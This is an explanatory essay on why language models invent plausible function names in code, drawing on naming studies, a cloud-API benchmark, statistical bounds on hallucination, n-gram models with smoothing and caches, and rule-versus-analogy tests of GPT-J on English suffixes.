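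The Hacker News thread probably has this bias. For example, adamgordonbell described a chatbot that answered questions from a company's documentation and occasionally invented a flag, an option for a command. The company treated the flag as product feedback, on the theory that the model had supplied what seemed intuitive. The comment doesn't give the flag's name, so readers can't judge that theory.

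Collecting every invented name, as researchers do when they run a fixed set of tasks, removes the bias from the counts but doesn't show how plausible the names are. Spracklen and colleagues measured how close invented package names were in spelling to real ones, which is not the same as plausibility. Jain and colleagues counted calls to nonexistent functions but didn't rate how well the names fitted.

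Selection is a weaker explanation for the report by momojo, who was describing what ChatGPT did nearly every time with the same library. A nonsensical function name would also have broken the script, as `imread` did, and momojo would have had to fix it.

According to Kalai and Vempala, hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models because they mostly produced gibberish. People could have picked out the best of that output too, yet trigram models never became known for plausible falsehoods. So selection alone is unlikely to explain why current models' inventions seem plausible. But this comparison concerns whole sentences. An API name may be only two or three subtokens long, so a trigram model could produce a reasonable one even if its sentences were incoherent.

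### Plausibility is the reader's judgement

A reader judges whether a name is plausible by working out what it probably means and whether that makes sense. If the reader would accept many different names for the same function, producing one of them is not very difficult.

Research on how people choose names suggests that the range of acceptable names is wide. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) asked people to name objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term for an object was below 0.20.

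Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, did something similar for code. In their first experiment, 234 students and professional developers read descriptions of programming problems, then named the variables and functions they would use or interpreted names that others had chosen. To estimate how likely two developers were to agree, the team squared the share of answers that each name received and added up the squares:

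$$P(\text{same name}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of different names and $p_i$ is the share of people who chose name $i$. If half the people chose one name and the rest were split evenly among five others, the result would be $0.5^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.30$. The median over 47 versions of the questions was 0.069, and the values for functions ranged from 0.024 to 0.195.

One question asked people to name a function that checks whether a credit-card customer has any benefits left. The 41 people who read the description in Hebrew chose 40 different names.

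The description was in Hebrew because people copy words from what they have just read. When the English version used "benefit", almost everyone put "benefit" in the name. Readers of the Hebrew version also chose "treat", "gift" and "bonus". People therefore do some of the copying that CodeGemma did from its comment, and this doesn't show that they lack understanding.

Later studies found similarly low agreement with different methods. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) used non-verbal descriptions to reduce the influence of wording and found a median agreement of 0.049. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave people real or purpose-written code with meaningless variable names and asked for better ones. They attribute the low agreement partly to people including different concepts in a name, and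 partly to different views of what the name should express.

Understanding a name is much easier than choosing one. When Feitelson and colleagues showed people the function `arrangeFilesByName(files)`, 98 out of 100 agreed that it sorts a list of files. Readers can thus accept dozens of names they would never have chosen. The argument from plausibility therefore depends on the chance of writing *any* acceptable name, which is much higher than the chance of writing `to_vorl` in particular.

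People can also agree on a name's general meaning but disagree about what the function does. When asked about `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 people thought it calculates how much to pay, while 36 thought it transfers the money. A reader who finds a model's invented name sensible may be assuming a specific behaviour when the model represented a different one, or none.

But the names people choose vary within limits. In the same study, participants named a constant for the maximum number of benefits a customer could earn in a month. Many of the answers fitted a few templates, which Feitelson and colleagues call *molds*, such as `max_X` and `max_X_per_month`, with different words in place of X. A model whose names stay within these limits has picked up some regularity, though the human results show that this is a modest achievement compared with predicting the exact name.

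An exact match would be better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how generously a reader judges the name. But 6.9% isn't a fair benchmark for how often a knowledgeable person could guess a name in a real library, because the participants had no library to imitate. A pandas user who had seen `read_parquet` and `to_csv` could predict `to_parquet` quite confidently.

People who understand a task often choose different names for the same thing, so low agreement between models isn't evidence that they lack understanding.

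### Knowing the form of a name and knowing that it exists

Knowing what form a name would take is different from knowing that the function exists, as BogdanC's question about `to_sas` showed. So although an invented name is an error, it is not necessarily evidence against understanding.

CloudAPIBench helps to separate the two. It consists of 622 Python tasks, each of which stops just before a call to a particular function. Jain and colleagues estimated how common each function was by counting its name in relevant files from The Stack v2, a large public collection of code that developers use to train models. A call was valid only if it used a suitable function that exists and gave it an acceptable set of arguments. The table shows the percentage of valid calls for four of the twelve models:

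| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11–100 | 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0% | 22.7% | 5.2% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better on the same tasks, but the gap between common and rare functions matters more here than the absolute figures. Rare functions in a cloud library have names of much the same form as common ones. For example, the rare `get_network_resources` and the common `add_user_to_group` both start with a verb and use underscores. The gap must therefore come mostly from the models not knowing the particular functions.

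When GPT-4o failed on a rare function, 53% of its calls used a name that didn't exist, 34% used the right function with the wrong arguments, and 13% used another real function. It therefore invented a name in about a third of its attempts at rare functions.

Two of the benchmark's tasks show how the same way of guessing can lead to a real name or an invented one. The comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call" introduces a rare function, `send_dtmf_tones`. (DTMF tones are the sounds a telephone keypad makes.) A model could get this right by joining the comment's first three words. Doing the same with "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment" gives CodeGemma's invented name, and you can't tell from the form of either name which function exists.

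Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the comments from the official documentation, so they often contain words from the function's name. Some of the successes on rare functions may therefore be lucky guesses. A high score on common functions may reflect memory, which would make it weak evidence that the model understands naming conventions.

Jain and colleagues published only examples of the invented names, so the benchmark can't show that the names were well formed in general. Rare functions may also differ from common ones in ways other than frequency, although the team tried to balance the number of required arguments between the two groups. An experiment with documentation supports the idea that the model lacked specific facts. StarCoder2-3B made valid calls in 41.8% of all tasks. Adding the correct function's name to the prompt raised this to 52.7%, and adding its arguments as well raised it to 86.8%.

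### Why a good predictor would still invent names

Kalai and colleagues explain this kind of error statistically, by comparing generating a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones because spelling has patterns. Birthdays have no such patterns, so if a person's birthday isn't in the training text, the model can't infer it from the rest of the text, and any date it gives will probably be wrong.

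API names follow patterns, much as spelling does, but whether a particular function exists is partly arbitrary, like the date of someone's birthday. For example, pandas has `read_sas` but no `to_sas`, and no naming rule determines this. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a similar example: no rule dictates that *The Shining* came out in 1977, so a model has to learn the date from text that states it.

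Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts. Their proof uses a method from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five of the facts in a sample appears only once, then about one in five of the facts in further text will be new. A model that reproduces the overall pattern of its training text must therefore give about that much probability to facts that weren't in it. Since the model has no way to distinguish the true unseen possibilities from the false ones, and most are false, most of that probability will go to errors.

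The version by Kalai and colleagues in 2025 covers questions that each have one correct answer, apart from "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by $N$. Every question has at least $w$ wrong answers. The last term, $\delta$, measures *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

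Suppose that each question asks for a function's name and has 39 wrong answers for every right one, as it would if only one of the 40 names for the credit-card function were real. Suppose also that there are 100 million training examples, including 20 million questions that are answered exactly once. For a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound on the error rate is $0.20 - 0.051 - 0.015 = 0.134$, so at least 13% of its answers would be wrong even if the training text contained no errors.

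This proof assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be the correct answer. API names don't fully meet that condition, because conventions make some names likelier than others. A model that knows the pandas pattern can rule out most of the candidates for a function that writes Parquet files, so it may do better than the bound suggests. *Innovation* (2026) discusses a weaker assumption from Kalai and Vempala's work, under which some unseen statements may be likelier to be true than others, but only by up to a fixed factor. The bound is most relevant to what conventions don't determine, including whether a function exists.

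These errors are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues claim they are inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. Developers can later teach a model to say that it doesn't know, although the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In CloudAPIBench, models such as GPT-4o couldn't admit uncertainty because they were instructed to write a single call and nothing else.

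A model may also have some information about which facts it has learned well, even if it doesn't use that information. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes a way to reduce hallucinations by making a model miscalibrated, so that it gives more probability to well-learned facts. In CloudAPIBench, models tended to give lower probabilities to the names in invalid calls.

The statistical account therefore answers the objection that inventing names proves a lack of understanding. A model that knew naming conventions perfectly would still invent names if it had to guess which functions exist. But the bound applies to any learning method, so it doesn't support the claim that a model has learned an abstract convention. An n-gram model would lack the same facts, and it could invent names from its counts of token sequences.

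## How far can surface statistics explain invented names?

An n-gram model can invent `to_sas` by counting alone if it also has a way to give unseen pairs some probability and a memory of recent words. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### Inventing `to_sas` from counts

An n-gram model predicts the next item from the $n-1$ items before it and ignores everything earlier. The method goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, and its estimate is a ratio of counts:

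$$P(x_t \mid x_{t-n+1} \dots x_{t-1}) = \frac{\#(x_{t-n+1} \dots x_{t-1}\, x_t)}{\#(x_{t-n+1} \dots x_{t-1})}$$

Here $\#$ is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. With $n = 2$, the probability of "csv" after "to" is the count of "to csv" divided by the count of "to".

This bare model can produce new names with three or more parts. For example, it can build `get_user_token` from `get_user` and `user_token`. But it assigns zero probability to any pair that never occurred in its training data, so it could never write `to_sas`.

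*Smoothing* solves this by moving some probability to unseen sequences. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) describe one form, *back-off*, in *Infini-gram*. If a sequence has a count of zero, the model drops the earliest item and repeats this until it finds a shorter sequence that occurs. Another form takes a weighted average of the estimates from longer and shorter sequences.

A *cache* adds separate counts from the text the model is working on now. Programmers often repeat words within a file, so a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

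Suppose the training text contains `read_csv` 40 times, `read_json` 20 times, `read_sas` 5 times, `to_csv` 30 times, `to_json` 15 times and `to_excel` 10 times. That makes 120 names, of which 55 begin with "to". A user has asked for a SAS file, and the program has written `to_`. Give the pair count a weight of 0.8 and the overall frequency of the second part a weight of 0.2:

$$P(\text{sas} \mid \text{to}) = 0.8 \times \tfrac{0}{55} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{5}{120} = 0.008$$

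$$P(\text{csv} \mid \text{to}) = 0.8 \times \tfrac{30}{55} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{70}{120} = 0.553$$

Smoothing has made `to_sas` possible but very unlikely. Now add a cache with a weight of 0.4 that holds a single word from the user's request, "sas". The earlier estimates keep the remaining 0.6, so `to_sas` gets $0.6 \times 0.008 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.405$, and every other name shrinks:

| Second part | Count after `read_` | Count after `to_` | Smoothed probability after `to_` | With "sas" in the cache |
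|---|---|---|---|---|
| csv | 40 | 30 | 0.553 | 0.332 |
| json | 20 | 15 | 0.277 | 0.166 |
| excel | 0 | 10 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| sas | 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.405 |

The most probable name is now one that never occurs in the training text, and nothing in the program pairs `read_X` with `to_X`. The five occurrences of `read_sas` contribute only 0.005 to the result. For a format the program had never counted, such as the made-up Vorl, `to_vorl` would get 0.4 and also be the most probable name.

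So at least one program invents a sensible name without an abstract convention. How much that shows depends on the cache, which is responsible for nearly all of the result. For `to_sas` to beat `to_csv`, the cache's weight has to be above about 0.35, and the cache has to hold almost nothing besides "sas". If it held four words from the request, "save", "table", "as" and "sas", each would get a quarter of the cache's probability. `to_csv` would then win with 0.332, and the nonsensical `to_save` (0.100) would score almost as high as `to_sas` (0.105). Whoever leaves only "sas" in the cache has therefore already worked out which word in the request is the file format.

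*On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) describes a cache for code, built by Tu and colleagues, that stores whole n-grams from the surrounding code and gives their counts a large weight only if the current prefix has occurred there often. In a file that contains `read_sas` but no earlier `to_`, the prediction would depend mainly on the global counts, and `to_csv` would stay ahead.

### Systems that learned names from counts

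Programming researchers took up n-gram models because code is repetitive. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) fitted one to software and found that it captured a great deal of regularity. Regularity is usually measured by *entropy*, the average surprise per token in bits. Each one-bit drop halves the effective number of alternatives. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java's entropy under n-gram models is 3 to 4 bits lower than English's, which makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable.

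Code is more repetitive than English partly because its strict grammar often forces the next bracket or semicolon. But *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that Java was still more repetitive than English after accounting for grammar in several ways.

For API names, though, the overall figure is misleading. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites earlier work that found variable and function names cause most of the unpredictability in code, while syntax makes code look more predictable. In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) add that names make up almost 70% of the characters in code and that programmers coin new names much more often than prose writers coin words. They report that researchers had dealt with this by adding caches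 or splitting names into subtokens.

The clearest case of a counting program that follows naming conventions is Naturalize, which Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) present in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*. It suggests better names for things in a program, using a smoothed 5-gram model. For each name, it looks at the tokens on either side and retrieves other names that occurred in the same surroundings elsewhere in the project. It then puts each candidate into the code and scores the result:

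$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N} \log P(y)$$

Here $y$ is the piece of code containing the candidate, and $N$ is its length in tokens. The code most typical of the project gets the highest score.

Naturalize considers a name's context as well as how common the name is. In one of the paper's examples, a Microsoft programmer had given the name `res` to a parameter of type `QueryResults`, and a reviewer found it too vague. Naturalize would be very unlikely to propose `i`, even though it is one of the most common names in code, because the sequence `QueryResults i` is rare. The programmer eventually chose `queryResults`.

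Allamanis and colleagues tested the system on ten popular Java projects by training it on all but one file of a project and checking whether it could recover the names in the remaining file. When it made suggestions at half of the possible places, its top suggestions included the original name 94% of the time. The test covered method calls and types as well as variables. The researchers also sent 18 changes based on the system's output to five projects, which accepted 14.

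The developers of JUnit, a testing framework, rejected a suggestion from Naturalize to rename `e` as `t`, because their convention was to use `e` everywhere. The researchers then showed them the places in JUnit's own code that had produced the suggestion, and the developers changed those places to match the convention. The suggestion reflected the names programmers had used, which didn't always follow the convention, and counts alone can't distinguish a convention from a common lapse.

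Naturalize also can't invent names. All of its candidates come from the training text, and it replaces every name that occurs only once there with the same placeholder. So the model can predict that an unusual name belongs in a certain spot, but not what the name should be.

Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2015) removed that limit in *Suggesting Accurate Method and Class Names*. Their model composes names from subtokens, so it can propose names that are absent from its training data. The paper's project page gives F1 scores of 60% for methods and 55% for classes when the model had to name only 20% of them. F1 combines how much of the model's proposal is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. These scores don't separate new names from old ones, so they don't measure how good the invented names were.

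This model is also a doubtful example of surface statistics. It is a neural network that represents contexts and names as learned lists of numbers and scores a name by how well the two match. Allamanis and colleagues chose this design because a good method name describes what the method does, which is rarely clear from the few tokens next to the name. So a system that composed names well enough to be useful was already using more than a table of counts.

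### How much of a language model do counts capture?

Current language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network, and don't contain tables of counts. Their output could still be close to what such a table would produce. If it were, surface statistics would explain invented names well enough in practice, regardless of how the models work internally.

A model that only repeated its training text would never write a new sequence. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, tested whether Pythia-12B, whose 334 billion tokens of training text are public, writes new sequences. They had it write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each and searched the training text for every sequence in those documents. For comparison, they ran the same search on posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the training text was collected.

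| Length of sequence | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model copied long passages more than people do. Many were software licences and boilerplate code, including one 64-token run that occurs about 45,000 times in the training text. But the model produced slightly more new token pairs than people do. API names are often only a few tokens long, so the results for short sequences matter more here.

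McCoy and colleagues had found the reverse in 2021. In their smaller models, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, only 2–3% of token pairs were new, against 6% in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference in scale may explain this, but they also found that larger Pythia models wrote less novel text than smaller ones, so model size alone can't be the reason. Always picking the most probable token also reduced novelty, lowering the share of new 10-token sequences from 93% to 69%.

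New pairs rule out pure copying but not counting, since smoothed counts also produce new pairs, as they did with `to_sas`. These figures also don't show whether the new pairs made sense.

A more direct approach is to test how well counting can predict text from an enormous amount of data. Liu and colleagues built infini-gram, an $n$-gram model that doesn't fix $n$ in advance. It finds the longest stretch of text leading up to the next token that occurs anywhere in the training data, then counts what came next. In a test on human-written documents, with overlapping documents removed from the training data, it gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model.

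Most of that gain comes from long exact matches. When infini-gram could match at least 15 preceding tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing common phrases and long words like "hippopotamus", but not at recalling facts. Invented names tend to arise where this method is weakest, because a program that uses an obscure or private library soon stops matching anything in the training text.

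Liu and colleagues compared counts mainly with human text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared them with a transformer's own predictions. He used a family of 378 rules, each of which looks at up to seven preceding tokens and either keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for instance, a rule with a wildcard in place of "tired" would pool the counts for "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". For every prediction, Nguyen found the rule that came closest to the transformer and checked whether the two had the same most likely token. He also tried a single back-off rule throughout:

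| Training text | Best rule for each prediction | One fixed back-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple children's stories) | 78–79% | 57% |
| Wikipedia | 65–68% | 44% |

Nguyen chose the best match from 378 n-gram rules for each prediction after seeing the transformer's answer, so the 79% is not the share of a language model that n-grams explain. He says explicitly that the rules describe the predictions without explaining them.

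The match isn't just luck. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance between the transformer's probabilities and those of the best rule on TinyStories was 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the fixed rule. So a rule based on simple counts usually resembles the transformer's prediction. But this doesn't explain how the transformer arrives at that rule rather than one of the other 377. The selection could be simple, or it could depend on a naming convention.

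Nguyen's transformers were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He thinks leading models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of a model writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided the problem of choosing rules afterwards. They tried to predict the probability a model gives a word from only the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They tested more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with up to 12 billion parameters, on sentences that weren't in the training data.

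Early in training, the three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. That share later fell, but after the first few steps they always explained at least half of the variation. The share fell most in the largest models, during the period when they started to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues take this to mean that the larger models had begun to use more complex cues.

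Half the variation is a lot for three numbers to explain, but naming conventions could explain much of the rest. The words were also ordinary English, not names in code. A correlation can't show that a model computes anything like a 5-gram probability, because a model that had learned real rules of English would also give high probabilities to common phrases.

How well n-grams imitate a large model matters in practice for *speculative decoding*, in which a fast model drafts a few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reports that large models accepted far fewer tokens from n-gram drafts than from small neural ones, although n-gram models run so fast that they can still save more time.

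Transformers also aren't especially good at learning tables of counts. Svete and Cotterell proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than counting methods did. This is some evidence that a transformer doesn't just memorise a table, and that it does better when the entries have something in common, as names that follow conventions do.

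### Where counting runs into trouble

The worked example succeeded because the cache contained the useful word and the useful prefix had just been written, but neither condition is guaranteed in a real program.

Distance is the most familiar problem. A trigram model can't use a word outside its window, as the sentences about "her mind" and "his mind" showed, and longer windows take a lot of storage. According to Liu and colleagues, a table of 5-grams for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes.

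A cache recovers distant words but not the pattern they appeared in. Suppose a private library saves tables with `dump_csv` and `dump_json`, both defined 400 lines back, and the user now wants a Vorl file. A cache of single words raises the probabilities of "dump", "csv", "json" and "vorl" equally at every position in the line, so it makes `vorl_dump` as likely as `dump_vorl`. A cache of pairs records that "csv" and "json" follow "dump", so it correctly starts with "dump" but then writes `dump_csv`. Some mixture of the two would produce `dump_vorl`, but someone would have to tune it for that purpose.

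Paraphrase is a different problem because the request may not contain the word that the name needs. Suppose a user asks for a "spreadsheet". With only that word in the cache, the program from the worked example gives `to_spreadsheet` a probability of 0.400, `to_csv` 0.332 and `to_excel` 0.097. The most likely name is invented, even though the training data contains `to_excel`, the correct name and the one a person who knew pandas would write.

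Surface statistics could explain how a program links "spreadsheet" to "Excel". The words often occur near each other, so the program could learn the link by counting, and similarity of meaning was one of the three quantities that Michaelov and colleagues used. But CSV files also open in spreadsheet software, and the program can't determine from the association between words which of the two formats the user wants.

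In the published CodeGemma example, a cache could easily have supplied the words of `get_latest_upgrade_details`. A fitting name would be much harder to explain with counts if the request were paraphrased to contain none of the name's words.

In a new context, such as a library absent from the training data, counting can still predict a name from average usage in other contexts. Back-off discards the unfamiliar part of the context and uses the rest, which is enough to explain why ChatGPT wrote `imread` for momojo's library.

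But the unfamiliar part also contains a new library's own conventions. Even with `image_put` and `image_list` in the prompt, a back-off model with no cache would still tend to write `imread`, because it has no counts for sequences that contain those names. It would need some way to use a pattern that appears only in the prompt. None of Nguyen's rules can do this, because they look up what followed similar tokens in the training text, and he deliberately left out whatever a model learns from its prompt.

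### When counts turn into a convention

Each of these failures has a statistical repair. The trouble is that the repairs gradually turn the count table into something else.

A program could instead count categories of words. It could group "csv", "json" and "sas" because they all occur after `read_`, without being told that they are file formats, and then learn that members of this group follow `to_`. If each member is as likely there as it is overall, `to_sas` gets a probability of 5/120, or 0.042. This is five times its smoothed probability, and the method needs no cache. Nguyen's own rules used individual tokens, but he speculates that large models might apply rules to categories.

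A program can go further by counting patterns with a gap in them. Suppose 100 training files contain some `read_X` and, later, a method beginning with `to_`, and the format is the same in both names in 60 of those files. A program that stores this fact can give `to_vorl` a probability of 0.6 as soon as it reads `read_vorl`, even though it has never seen "vorl" before.

The program found the 0.6 by reading files and counting, as it did its other statistics. But this number applies to any format X, so changing it to zero would make the program stop expecting `to_json`, `to_sas` and `to_vorl` all at once. That meets the definition of an abstract convention, so the program has learned one by gathering statistics.

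In both accounts, the model learns naming conventions from examples, as people also must when nobody has written a convention down. The accounts differ over whether the model learns something general that applies to many names, or only a large number of separate facts about particular strings.

Calling something an n-gram model doesn't establish that it uses only surface statistics. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, describe *tree-grams*, which they class as n-gram models because they predict the next token from a fixed window of up to 32 tokens. But a tree-gram also repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens into hidden nodes, in successive layers, and training determines what the nodes represent. With windows of up to about eight tokens, tree-grams came close to the best achievable prediction on TinyStories and did much better than the other n-gram methods. Deep transformers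 did better with longer windows, although Das and colleagues say this may be because the tree-grams were poorly tuned.

A tree-gram trained on code might or might not have a hidden node that is active only for file formats. We can't tell which from the label "n-gram model". Its output would also be weak evidence, because for any finite list of names, someone could write a table of counts that produces exactly that list.

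This makes the claim that "statistics are enough" ambiguous. Its strict form, which allows only short sequences, smoothing and a cache of recent words, makes testable predictions. A model should write `to_spreadsheet` when asked for a spreadsheet, and should struggle to extend `dump_` to a new format. If a model handles these cases correctly instead, a defender can add categories, then patterns with gaps, and still call the result statistics. The claim then fits every possible outcome. It also no longer conflicts with the view that the model has learned a convention, because a count of how often `to_X` follows `read_X` is that convention expressed as a frequency.

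## Do models extend word patterns by rule or by analogy?

Linguists have argued for decades over whether people form new words by applying rules or by analogy with words they remember. They test this with made-up words, and researchers have run similar tests on language models. Inventing an API name poses much the same problem, although the tests don't cover it. A model that writes `to_vorl` has to extend a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar item.

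### Wugs and past tenses

The best-known experiment of this kind is the *wug test*, which the psychologist Jean Berko published in 1958. Berko showed children an imaginary creature and told them, "This is a wug." She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "Now there are two ...". The children couldn't have remembered the answer, "wugs", because "wug" wasn't a word. According to the usual interpretation, which Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) give in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, a child who answers correctly has an internal representation of the English plural rule.

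But a child who remembered "bugs" and "mugs" could produce "wugs" without a rule. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple neural network to turn the present tense of English verbs into the past tense. They used it to argue that a system can behave lawfully with "no explicit representation of the rule". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised the network in 1988. Pinker and others then defended a *dual-mechanism* theory, in which people form regular past tenses like "walked" by rule and rely on memory and analogy for irregular ones like "sang".

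The dispute continues. Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen (2021), in *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning*, cite a 2018 network whose developers claim that it avoids the faults Pinker and Prince found. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, argue that today's networks, though more accurate, still share many of the early ones' shortcomings when compared with children.

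A pattern's frequency alone doesn't show whether people extend it by rule or by analogy. Only 2.6% of German nouns form their plural with -s, yet some linguists consider -s the regular default because people use it for made-up nouns slightly more often than its frequency would suggest. Heitmeier and colleagues note that others think a default rule adds nothing to the explanation.

If a naming pattern is regular, a rule and an analogy predict the same name, so a model that invents regular names hasn't been proven to have stored a rule. To distinguish the two, researchers need a pattern for which a rule and an analogy predict different names.

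### How a rule learner and an analogy model decide

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in the English suffixes -ity and -ness, which turn adjectives into nouns. The adjective's ending sometimes determines which suffix it takes. All adjectives in -ish take -ness, like "selfishness", while most in -able take -ity, like "availability". Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either suffix.

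The team studied GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public. They trained two much simpler programs from cognitive science on the adjectives and nouns of this type in the Pile. One program learns rules and the other works by analogy. The team then checked which program's choices were closer to GPT-J's on adjectives that don't appear in the Pile.

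The rule learner is the *Minimal Generalization Learner*, or MGL. It starts with individual pairs, such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity", and looks for what they have in common. It merges narrow rules into broader ones, such as "add -ity after -tive". Each rule's reliability score is the share of matching words that follow the rule, reduced if there are few examples. A rule that holds for 900 words out of 1,000 therefore scores higher than one that holds for 9 out of 10. For a new adjective, the program applies the most reliable rule that fits.

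The analogy program is the *Generalized Context Model*, or GCM. It stores all the examples and derives no rules. To choose a suffix for a new adjective, it compares the adjective with every stored one and adds up the similarities on each side. The usual formula, which goes back to the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, is

$$P(\text{ness} \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{ness}} n_j\, e^{-d_{ij}/s}}{\sum_{j \in \text{ness}} n_j\, e^{-d_{ij}/s} + \sum_{j \in \text{ity}} n_j\, e^{-d_{ij}/s}}$$

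Here $i$ is the new adjective, $j$ runs over the stored adjectives that take each suffix, and $d_{ij}$ measures how different two adjectives sound. $s$ controls how quickly a stored adjective's influence falls with distance, and $n_j$ is its weight. Because the fall is exponential, a few close neighbours can outweigh many distant ones. If $s$ is 1, an adjective at distance 1 counts as much as 20 adjectives at distance 4.

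Each program has two versions. One counts each word once, so every $n_j$ is 1. The other counts every occurrence, so a noun that appears 1,000 times has 1,000 times the weight of a noun that appears once. Linguists call these *type* and *token* counts, but "per word" and "per occurrence" avoid confusion with the tokens that a language model reads.

The made-up adjective "pepulative" shows how the programs can disagree. Both versions of the rule learner apply "add -ity after -tive" and produce "pepulativity". Real adjectives in -lative also form more nouns with -ity (88) than with -ness (27), and the per-word analogy model favours "pepulativity" too. But "manipulative" sounds very similar to "pepulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Neighbours like this lead the per-occurrence analogy model to favour "pepulativeness", which GPT-J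 also preferred.

### GPT-J and 200 made-up adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues made 50 such adjectives for each of the four endings by recombining pairs of letters from real ones. They checked that neither the adjectives nor their two possible nouns occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they calculated the probability GPT-J gave each noun by combining the probabilities of the noun's tokens, and counted the more probable noun as GPT-J's choice. Since wording can change a model's answers, they used 12 prompts and averaged the results. Some included an explicit request for a noun, while others contained only the adjective and an arrow.

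The table shows how often each program's choice matched GPT-J's:

| Ending | Nouns in the Pile (-ity / -ness) | Rules, per word | Rules, per occurrence | Analogy, per word | Analogy, per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

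All four programs chose -ity for every -able adjective and -ness for every -ish adjective, so the scores in the first two rows are identical and can't show which mechanism GPT-J uses. The rows do show that a program with no rules can extend a regular pattern to new words without exception. On these two endings, that program was more consistent than GPT-J, which produced "turgeishity" and "prienishity" with one of the prompts.

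On the variable endings, -ous and -ive, the best analogy model matched GPT-J more closely than the best rule learner did. The analogy model scored 0.703 for -ous and the rule learner 0.657, a statistically significant difference. For -ive, the scores were 0.688 and 0.662, and the difference was not significant. With 50 adjectives per ending, the analogy model's lead was about two words for -ous and one for -ive.

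The analogy model's lead also depends on counting every occurrence of a word. When it counted each word only once, it matched GPT-J less often than either version of the rule learner. So the table supports analogy in which common words have more influence, but not analogy over rules in general.

### The evidence from word frequency

These results are consistent with a dual mechanism, with analogy for variable endings and a rule for regular ones like -ish. Hofmann and colleagues tried to exclude this possibility using real words. They reasoned that a system with a rule for -ish wouldn't need to store "selfishness", so it should be equally confident about common and rare nouns in -ishness. A system that works by analogy would have to store examples, so it should be more confident about the common nouns.

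The first test checked whether GPT-J remembers individual nouns, using 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings. GPT-J preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile in 89.5% of cases. Even for -ive, where the ending is a poor guide, it did so in 84.2% of cases.

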